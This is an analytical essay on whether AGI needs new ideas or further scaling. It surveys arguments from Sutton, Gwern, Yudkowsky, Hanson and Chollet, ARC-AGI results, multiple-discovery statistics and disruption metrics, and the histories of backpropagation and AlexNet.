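Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward). Transformer summarises it as the claim that general, brute-force computation usually works better than trying to recreate human thinking. Sutton drew the lesson from a pattern in the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress slows, compute gets cheaper, and a general method that can use the extra compute overtakes their program. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more compute.

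Sutton's essay is more about which ideas to look for than about whether new ideas are needed, since somebody still had to invent the learning methods that could make use of cheap compute. Sutton doesn't think language models are such a method in the long run. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that they learn from what people have written instead of from the consequences of their own actions, and that systems that learn from experience will overtake them. One of the most cited authorities for scaling therefore agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong place to start.

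Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, made a stronger claim in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). OpenAI had just published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could learn to do many tasks it hadn't been trained for from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern distinguished a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that AGI needs many separate algorithms, like the parts of a brain, and that compute helps researchers find them one by one. The strong hypothesis is that a simple architecture that scales is enough, because a large network will develop sophisticated abilities as the easiest way to do well on a wide range of data.

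A detective story illustrates the mechanism behind the strong hypothesis. A model can predict most of the words from grammar and common phrases, but to predict the name that follows "the murderer is", it has to follow the plot. As training removes the easy errors, correcting the rest increasingly requires something like reasoning. This makes it plausible that predicting text can teach general abilities, but it doesn't show that a model will learn them in a reasonable time. Developers have also added training methods that GPT-3 lacked, so progress since 2020 alone can't confirm the strong hypothesis.

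Jack Morris, an AI researcher, gives data the credit. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, Morris reduces the field's recent history to four breakthroughs and matches each with a new source of data:

- Deep neural networks (2012) learned from ImageNet.
- Transformers (2017) learned from the text of the web.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF (2022), let models learn from people's ratings of their answers.
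- Reasoning models (2024) learned from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer automatically.

The underlying methods are much older. Morris traces reinforcement learning to work published in 1992 and the standard way of training language models to Claude Shannon in the 1940s. Even RLHF is older than the list suggests, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017.

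Morris's best evidence is that one group of researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of architecture in hundreds of ways, and it ended up performing about as well as the transformer when trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it, and that if nobody had invented the transformer, another kind of model would have learned from the web.

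But a dataset is of little use until somebody knows how to learn from it. Compilers had been checking programs for half a century before anyone used them to train a reasoning model, and the web was already vast in 2010. Morris writes that each breakthrough "unlocked" its data, and the method that unlocked it was an idea, even if it combined old parts. The group with the alternative architecture also knew how well a transformer could do, and a team that knows this can judge when to keep trying. Still, the experiment shows that the exact form of the idea may matter less than its inventors think.

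Morris expects the next breakthrough to come from video or robots, and LeCun also wants AI to learn from video. Morris thinks learning from video may only require more efficient models or bigger computers, while LeCun thinks predicting pixels is the wrong task.

Clark makes the related claim that most day-to-day research is routine. But the small part that isn't could still determine how fast research goes, as deciding did in the 100-hour project.

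### A few large insights or many small ones

People who think AGI needs new ideas disagree about how many. John Carmack, a video-game programmer who founded an AGI company in 2022, has guessed in interviews that fewer than six key insights remain, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He also expects the program for an AGI to take tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions, which one person could write. Carmack offers these estimates as judgements from experience, and it is hard to see how anyone could count the missing insights in advance.

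Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, debated the same question at length on their shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends on a small number of deep insights into how to build a mind. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans build rockets. A few changes in design apparently made an enormous difference.

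Hanson credited human success to culture, which let people accumulate and share millions of small discoveries. He expected machine intelligence to grow similarly, with most of its power coming from a large stock of knowledge and specialised tools, and only a little from the architecture that holds them together. Most economic growth also comes from small improvements in many places, although famous inventions get more attention.

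If Yudkowsky is right, AI should improve in jumps, and a small team with the right insight could overtake everyone else, perhaps within days if its system can improve itself. Extra researchers and chips would do little until someone had that insight. If Hanson is right, progress should be fairly smooth and depend on the field's total effort, and the leading projects should stay close together because they can copy or buy each other's improvements.

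The number of insights AGI requires also affects how reliable a forecast can be. Suppose it requires 5 insights, one after another, and each takes a random time averaging 4 years. The expected wait is 20 years, with a standard deviation of about 9 years. If it instead requires 500 small insights averaging about two weeks each, the expected wait is still 20 years, but the standard deviation falls to less than one year. People who extrapolate trends in AI are in effect assuming that the remaining insights are many and small, or that the large ones have already arrived.

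AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, briefly reopened the debate in 2017. It learned Go only by playing against itself, and within three days it could beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson answered that a jump in one narrow game is weak evidence about a system that has to do everything.

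Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A fairly simple architecture works across a very wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But it works only after training on a vast amount of human knowledge, as Hanson would have expected, and reaching the present level took billions of dollars and thousands of people. No small team has yet overtaken the rest of the field with a secret insight. That counts against Yudkowsky's forecast so far, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

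### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet came close to saying in advance what would prove him wrong, which is rare in this dispute. In 2019, while a researcher at Google, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Chollet designed them so that memorising would not help, which also meant that more data and compute should not help much.

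In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, offered more than $1 million for a system that could solve over 85% of the puzzles. The best general language models of the time solved about 5%. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* quotes Knoop's slogan, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." Knoop thought that a transformer could in principle represent long, exact chains of reasoning but lacked the right learning algorithm. He expected the winning idea to come from an outsider.

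In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Knoop and Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, has since published two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to combine. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In both cases frontier models did very badly at first and much better within a year:

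| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | low single digits (at release) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

ARC Prize reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. People can solve all of the benchmark's games.

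GPT-6 Astra also has a much higher score on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and decides what the model can remember. ARC Prize compares models using the Standard harness, which is the same for every company. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, and the 37-point difference shows how much the surrounding software can matter. If those features help with long tasks in general, engineers have made up for a weakness in memory that many people thought would need a new theory of learning. If they help mainly with games like these, we can infer little about AGI from the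 99.9% score. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI.

These results weaken one popular argument. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* used the puzzles to question whether language models can really learn a new idea from a few examples in a prompt. It reasoned that a model with this ability should be able to solve them, and models now can. A sceptic can still say that the companies trained their models on thousands of similar puzzles, so the models resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. That objection is harder to make about the games in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize keeps partly hidden, but a developer can always build similar games and train models on them.

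Whether Knoop was right depends on whether reasoning models count as a new idea. Chollet thinks they do. When o3's results came out, he wrote that nobody could have got them by giving GPT-4 more compute, and that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data was not enough. On this reading, five years of scaling failed to solve the puzzles and a new idea then solved them, as he and Knoop had said. But the idea came from one of the largest laboratories, not from an outsider.

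On the other reading, reasoning models are another form of scaling. They use the same transformer, with a type of reinforcement learning that goes back to the 1990s, and they use more compute for training and for answering each question. The extra compute per puzzle raised o3's score by nearly 12 points. When Patel asked Sutskever what the field was now scaling, he said companies had moved from scaling one kind of training to scaling another. But he added that if someone finds a whole new way to train models, it becomes unclear whether to call that scaling or a better use of resources.

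The later gains are even harder to classify, because the leading companies no longer publish their methods in detail. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 could have come from one clever idea, hundreds of small fixes or a larger training run. Sequoia Capital's article also describes an older case that should make people cautious about such tests. In 1972 Terry Winograd claimed that computers could not work out certain ambiguous sentences without understanding the world. By 2019 the language model BERT could get 90% of such sentences right, but few people concluded that it understood the world.

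### How large must a change be?

Researchers' answers about whether scaling is enough also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Brodsky writes in *Beyond big models*, on IBM's website, that most of the researchers believe deep learning alone isn't enough, which is a stronger claim. LeCun, for example, would reject current approaches, but he proposes to replace them with other forms of deep learning. Respondents may also have differed on whether "current approaches" in early 2025 included reasoning models.

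Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. According to a CMSWire article, he told an interviewer that known techniques can still be improved a lot, and that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". John D. Cook's blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that DeepMind splits its effort evenly between scaling and innovation because he expects to need both. The post also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says only that "it's hard to know what we need". Cook adds that people who thought the field needed nothing more three years earlier would have missed reasoning models and tool use.

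Hassabis, Morris, LeCun and Deutsch could all see the same AGI built without having to admit a mistake. Suppose that in 2030 a company builds one from a transformer trained largely on video, with a new component that lets it keep learning after release. Hassabis could count the new component as one of his breakthroughs, Morris could credit the video, and LeCun could say that language models had indeed been a dead end, while Deutsch might still be waiting for the theory.

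In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how long a change of a given size should take. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and denies that AGI must then be far away. Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last big change came $a$ years ago, the chance that the next one comes within $t$ years is

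$$P = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

This reaches 50% when $t = a$ and 25% when $t = a/3$. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so there was a 25% chance of something equally important within three years. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the figure is about five years. The same formula gives very different answers for smaller and larger changes:

| Size of the change | Last example | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
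|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| New architecture | Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| New approach to learning | Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| New foundation for the field | Neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 23 years | 70 years |

People who think AGI needs another advance like reasoning models should therefore expect AGI almost as soon as people who think it needs nothing new. Those who agree with Deutsch might have to wait until late in the century.

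The formula uses no information about AI, so it gives only a rough starting point. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter, because the number of researchers has grown fast and AI systems are beginning to help them. But the estimate covers only one change, and that change might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI needed two independent changes as large as the transformer, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of getting both in that time would be about 6%.

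Alexander also argues that if scaling failed, switching to a new paradigm would cause little delay. Laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then progress would resume. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the big computers now exist.

This depends on what alternatives the laboratories already have. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that everyone did the same thing and the field ended up with more companies than ideas. If he is right, a laboratory that suddenly needed an alternative would find mostly variations on its current method. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls that the researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that a system built to imitate people can be turned into one that keeps learning. If Byrnes is right, a successor to language models might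 have to learn their abilities from scratch, and progress would resume from well below the level they had reached.

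## How can the history of AI research test the claim?

Hassabis, Morris, LeCun and Deutsch could all live with the same AGI in 2030 because their views make few firm predictions. The past allows a stricter test. The missing-ideas claim is about what AGI needs now, but it draws support from a more general view that original ideas have usually set the pace of AI. The opposing view is that compute, data or engineering usually did. Each implies things about the historical record that could turn out to be false:

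| | If ideas were scarce | If other inputs were scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Time from idea to success | Short | Long, ending when hardware or data arrive |
| Independent rediscovery | Rare | Common, often in several places at once |
| More compute, same method | Little gain | Large gain |

The last prediction is the easiest to test, because researchers can run old methods on new computers. Kaiming He and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale with their residual networks. Adding layers without shortcut connections raised the error slightly, and adding shortcuts without more layers barely changed it, but doing both cut it by about three percentage points. A researcher would conclude that the field lacked an idea after seeing only the first result, or that shortcuts were worthless after seeing only the second. A fair test therefore has to vary the method and the scale separately and then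 together.

### Which ingredient arrived last?

Suppose somebody publishes an idea in year $I$, everything else the advance needs becomes available in year $R$, and the advance succeeds in year $S$. Success has to wait for the later of the two:

$$S \ge \max(I, R).$$

If $I$ is later than $R$, the field was waiting for the idea. If $R$ is later, it was waiting for hardware, data or materials.

The history of technology includes inventions delayed by a lack of suitable materials and others delayed because nobody had the idea. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its own. Brian Potter, who writes about technological progress, judges in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that the materials of the 1920s almost certainly ruled out a working one. By contrast, the ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in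 place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whose finding Potter describes in a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily.

Sometimes success comes long after the field has both the idea and the means. In such a case the field lacked either the judgement to see that the idea was good or the engineering labour to make it work. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that a published discovery often goes unnoticed until somebody makes it again. A thirty-year lag is therefore not automatically evidence that compute was the bottleneck.

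The year $R$ is also hard to pin down, because the amount of compute an idea needed becomes clear only when somebody succeeds. Suppose a method from 1990 first works in 2012, on 2012 hardware. Hardware seems to have held the method back for 22 years. Then, in 2020, somebody gets the same result with a hundredth of the compute by choosing better starting weights. If chips double in power every two years, good enough hardware already existed in about 1999. For the 13 years after that, the field lacked a small idea, a better way to choose starting weights.

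### Counting multiple discoveries

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines a multiple discovery as two or more people arriving at a similar theory or invention independently, and often simultaneously. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 of them. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. If that holds for AI, ideas are rarely the bottleneck.

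Ogburn and Thomas did not count the discoveries that only one person made, so their list can't give a rate. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects studies that can, and Potter produced a rate of his own by taking about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia timeline of historic inventions and checking each for rivals:

| What the researchers counted | Share with independent discovery |
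|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects (1966 survey) | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures (1999–2017) | 2.9% |
| US patent applications (1996–2012) | at most about 0.02% |
| Historic inventions (1800–1970), any serious parallel effort or workable description | 55% |
| The same inventions, more than one success or near-success | 38% |

The rates differ mainly because the first three rows cover ordinary work and the last two cover famous inventions, and more people work on a problem when they expect it to matter. Clancy calculates that if an idea's discoverer gives up and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does so within twenty years. At 10% a year, that chance drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that many other people could discover the central ideas in science but few would discover the minor ones, and that the ideas most at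 risk are those whose importance nobody can see beforehand.

Potter's two rows also show how much the result depends on what counts as a rival. Most historic inventions had independent rivals if unsuccessful attempts count (105 of 190), but not if the rival had to succeed or come close (72 of 190). Neither figure fits Lemley's stronger claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that surveys show almost all significant technologies had two or more nearly simultaneous inventors.

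Even an accurate rate of multiples is ambiguous because, as Merton noticed, the record usually includes the people who made a discovery but not those who worked on the same problem and failed. Suppose each researcher in a field has a 0.2% chance of finding a certain idea. With 1,000 researchers, somebody finds it 86% of the time, and in 69% of those cases at least one other person finds it too. With 100 researchers and an equally difficult idea, somebody finds it only 18% of the time, and only about 10% of those discoveries are multiples. AI research has grown enormously, so multiples should have become more common even if ideas haven't become any easier to find.

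Merton concluded from this that a funding agency that allows only one team per problem, to avoid duplication, may reduce the chance that anyone solves it. He used the same reasoning to reconcile the importance of genius with the frequency of multiple independent discoveries. He argued that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. If so, a large field can make up for the lack of an exceptional person, which counts against the view that AGI depends on one.

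Merton also made a bolder claim that is much harder to test. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as saying that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. As Brooke describes the argument, those single discoveries would have been multiples if someone hadn't published first. But then finding a second discoverer confirms the theory, while failing to find one doesn't count against it.

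The theory can be tested when researchers can't read each other's work. Clancy describes how scientists on the two sides of the First World War wrote about increasingly different topics once journals stopped arriving on time. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans largely neglected, and Soviet work helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. These cases suggest that capable people can miss an idea for decades. They don't show whether this happens with the most important ideas, which may have crossed the border or occurred to people on both sides.

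AI laboratories now provide a weaker version of the same experiment, because they keep many methods secret. If a company releases a model with a new ability and says little about how it works, the time its rivals take to match it is a rough measure of how hard the idea was to find. This measure will usually underestimate the difficulty, because the release shows that the ability is possible and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them.

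### Output per researcher

Economists approach the scarcity of ideas by dividing progress by effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}.$$

Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. Their best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. They kept the 18-fold figure in the 2020 journal version of the paper.

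The size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. It is 8-fold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. It is 347-fold if only Intel's spending is counted, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of estimated semiconductor research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth. There is a fall under every definition tried, and also in research on crop yields and medicine and in more than 85% of the firms examined.

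Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises the technology by a fixed percentage, so a new kind of transistor and a thousand small repairs to a production line count equally if they raise density by the same amount. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The spending they measure covers equipment and materials as well as people. The 18-fold rise could therefore mean that good insights have become rarer, which would support the missing-ideas view, or that each one now takes much more expensive machinery to try out, which would support its opponents.

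If researchers duplicate each other's discoveries more often as their number grows, doubling their number produces less than twice as many new ideas. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 3/4$, which Bloom and colleagues use as a check, an 18-fold rise in effort counts as only an $18^{3/4} \approx 9$-fold rise in research, and the fall in productivity is about half as large. The more duplicate discoveries a field has, the more the fall in its measured productivity overstates how much harder new ideas have become to find.

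In AI, one could divide the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance by the research effort. But the effort would have to include compute for experiments as well as staff, and a falling ratio wouldn't show which of the two was the bottleneck.

### Disruption scores

A disruption score tries to measure originality from citations. The reasoning is that a paper which replaces earlier work will be cited without that work, while a paper which extends it will be cited along with it. For a given paper, let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite only its references. The score is

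$$CD = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}.$$

If ten later papers cite the paper but not its references, five cite both and five cite only its references, the score is $(10-5)/20 = 0.25$. Scores range from −1 to 1.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruptiveness scores had fallen for decades, across almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Many readers took this as evidence that science was becoming less original. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues attributed the decline to flaws in the data. A paper with no references gets the maximum score of 1 once it is cited. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score, but they still counted towards the average. Without them, the decline in scores almost disappeared for papers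 and shrank for patents. Holst and colleagues then checked 100 papers that the database listed as having no references and found references in 93 of them. They concluded that the falling average mainly reflected better record-keeping.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database, in which a fifth of the entries that could be matched weren't research. It included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which don't normally cite other work. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were also in the original study's database, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. When Park and colleagues excluded every work without references from the critics' data, they still found that disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

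That reply answers much of the criticism, but percentiles can make a small change look large. By Park and colleagues' figures, the predicted score for papers fell by 0.082 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is the difference between the median paper and one at the 93rd percentile. Most papers evidently have similar scores, so a slight shift moves a paper past many others. Some of the disagreement about whether the decline "disappears" may arise because the same change looks small in raw scores and large in percentiles.

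The broad decline in disruptiveness matters less for AI because Park and colleagues cite studies that find disruptiveness rising in young or fast-moving fields, including AI. That rise doesn't show that AI research has become more original. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) finds that the score captures whether a paper displaces its most cited reference. If researchers stop citing last year's model and cite a larger version instead, the paper on the larger version can score well without a new idea. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) goes further and objects to treating citation, a complex social practice, as a direct measure of innovation. Disruption scores are probably the least useful of these methods for deciding what held AI back.

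### What the record leaves out

Historians of technology mostly write about things that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers published 100 methods in 1990 and that five of them worked well once computers were a thousand times faster. A historian writing today would describe those five and conclude that the field had the ideas all along and lacked compute. But in 1990 nobody could tell the five from the other 95. The field lacked both the compute to test them all and the judgement to choose among them, like the laboratory that had three good proposals in a thousand.

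Failed attempts to scale up are also underreported. A company that spends a fortune training a larger version of its model and gets little for it has no reason to publish, so the record contains too few cases in which more compute achieved little. This favours the view that compute is what matters.

Importance is also easier to judge afterwards. Potter's timeline includes inventions that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction. He takes the high rate of multiples (inventions made independently by more than one person) as weak evidence that ideas whose importance is recognised late aren't especially likely to be missed, but no timeline can include an important idea that nobody ever had.

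Secrecy makes multiples more common, because people repeat work they can't see, but it also makes them harder to count. Clancy reports that when the US patent office began disclosing applications earlier, new applications that overlapped with ones already pending fell by 5 to 15%. As AI laboratories publish less, they probably make more of the same discoveries, while outsiders can count fewer of them.

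### One network, two verdicts

Any idea can count as old or new depending on how broadly it is described, and the description can change which input appears to have been scarce. Residual networks are an example. Defined broadly as "connections that skip layers", the idea was decades old by 2015 and went unused until researchers had the data, chips and training techniques for very deep networks, so the scarce inputs were those other ones. Defined more narrowly as "a shortcut that is always open and has nothing to learn, so that each block learns only a difference", the idea dates from the residual paper itself, which immediately set a record with existing hardware, so the scarce input was the idea.

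Whether there was a multiple discovery also depends on the definition. Highway networks, published seven months earlier, count as the same idea if the gates are a detail, but not if removing them was the point. A historian who picks the definition after learning the dates can therefore reach either conclusion. Even under the broader definition, the two discoveries weren't clearly independent, because He and colleagues cited the earlier work.

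### A procedure that could go wrong for either side

These problems suggest some rules for a fairer test:

1. Choose the advances by a rule, as Potter did with his timeline. For AI, the list might include every method that set a record on one of ten named benchmarks in a given period.
2. Write down what counts as each idea before looking for its earliest appearance. The definition should name the feature that made the difference in controlled experiments, if anyone has run them.
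3. Have two people independently record when the idea, the hardware, the data and the supporting techniques each became available, and which came last.
4. Include failures. One way is to draw methods at random from the conference papers of a past year and follow them forwards, whether or not they ever worked. Well-funded attempts to scale up a method belong on the list too.
5. Agree beforehand on which result would count against each side.

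The two readers will agree on some cases by luck. If each of them blames compute for 70% of the advances and something else for the rest, they would agree 58% of the time even if they assigned the labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Readers who agree on 30 of 40 advances seem to be doing well at 75%, but their kappa is only about 0.4. With a figure that low, the categories are probably too vague to support a verdict.

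To follow the last rule, someone who thinks ideas have set the pace might agree to give up that view if, in at least 14 of 20 advances, the idea had been in print for five years before the hardware or data arrived. An opponent could agree to do the same if, in at least 14 of the 20, everything else had been ready for five years before the idea. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 20 tosses about 6% of the time, so such a result would be suggestive but not overwhelming. A result near the middle would count against both general views, and the question would have to be settled one advance at a time.

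Twenty advances may also provide much less evidence than twenty independent cases would. If a dozen of them succeeded within a few years because researchers had all started using graphics chips, they are closer to one observation about hardware than to twelve separate observations. Adding more advances from the same few years wouldn't fix this. Researchers could get better evidence by recording today which published ideas they expect to matter and what each one still lacks, then checking the list in five years. Hindsight couldn't influence the choice of ideas, and the list would include those that failed.

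## What did the main advances in deep learning depend on?

Today's leading models build on five advances: backpropagation, the image-recognition network AlexNet, the transformer, the growth of OpenAI's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. A historian can ask which ingredient of each advance arrived last, though five famous successes can't settle whether ideas are scarce in general. A rough test is whether anyone could have run the decisive experiment years earlier, on the computers of the time.

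### Backpropagation

To train a neural network, a program has to work out how much each weight (the adjustable strength of a connection) contributed to an error. Backpropagation does this with the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output and working backwards. Let unit $i$ pass its output $y_i$ to the units $j$ in the next layer through weights $w_{ji}$, let $x_j$ be the total input to unit $j$, and let $E$ be the error. Then

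$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\,w_{ji}.$$

The left equation gives the effect of each weight on the error. The right one carries the calculation down to the layer below, where the same steps are repeated. One backward pass covers every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network once. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the error falls, which takes a million runs for a million weights. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once tried a learning machine that worked this way, and its failure put him off the whole approach.

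The mathematics of backpropagation was known long before the method became famous. Control theorists were using much the same equations by around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the efficient general method in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long calculations, and did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos, a student at Harvard, worked it out for networks in about 1971 but struggled for a decade to publish it. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, found it again in 1982 without knowing of either. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method famous, and credited David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) also describes repeated reinvention. *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (Cai and Yuan, 2020) reports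 that Geoffrey Hinton himself says he didn't invent it.

The experiments of 1986 were tiny. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units (units between input and output, whose role nobody specifies in advance) learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. That took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. In another, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts in two matching family trees, one English and one Italian. After 1,500 passes, it also got the other four right. Some hidden units had come to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, though nothing in the input identified either.

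The family-tree network had 576 weights. At about six operations per weight for each example, training it took roughly half a billion operations. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, could do up to 3 million operations a second, so it could have finished in about three minutes. The computers of 1970 were therefore not too slow or expensive for the experiments that convinced people. Minsky said in 1991 that they were perhaps too slow and expensive for Werbos's idea, which may be true of useful applications.

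The pioneers of the 1960s lacked something much smaller, a smooth curve in place of the sudden step between off and on in their artificial neurons. With a step, a slight change to a weight usually leaves the neuron's output exactly as it was, so the chain rule can't show how to adjust the weight. Bernard Widrow, who spent years trying to train networks with two layers, recalled that his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. But most researchers believed that real neurons either fire or don't, which counted against using a smooth curve. When Werbos offered Minsky evidence for a smoother model, Minsky replied that nobody would believe the two of them over the biologists. Werbos's thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later told him it was too simple for a Harvard doctorate.

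Even the people who made backpropagation famous were slow to accept it. Hinton told Rumelhart that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and spent over a year on a method of his own before coming back to it. None of the students in his group would program it, so he wrote the code himself in a weekend. By then the formula had been available for more than a decade, with computers fast enough to test it, but the field lacked people who thought the test worthwhile. The original part of the 1986 work was examining the hidden units and showing that they had learned something meaningful. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by Jürgen Schmidhuber, credits the 1986 paper with that demonstration and with making the method popular. Schmidhuber has long argued that earlier inventors deserve more recognition, so his crediting the 1986 paper is fairly reliable evidence of its contribution.

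### AlexNet

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across every part of an image, so a filter that detects edges in one corner also detects them in the others. Kunihiko Fukushima published such a network around 1980, and Yann LeCun trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Most computer vision researchers then ignored these networks for over twenty years.

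In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. The right label was missing from its top five predictions on 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used a network with 60 million parameters. Training it took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks.

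Nobody could have run that experiment in 1989. Training one network takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and a fast workstation of the time, at 10 million operations a second, would have needed about 1,600 years. The images weren't available either. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, after paying people online to label millions of photographs from the web. Deciding to collect them also took research judgement, since most of the field was working on better algorithms and saw little prestige in building a bigger dataset.

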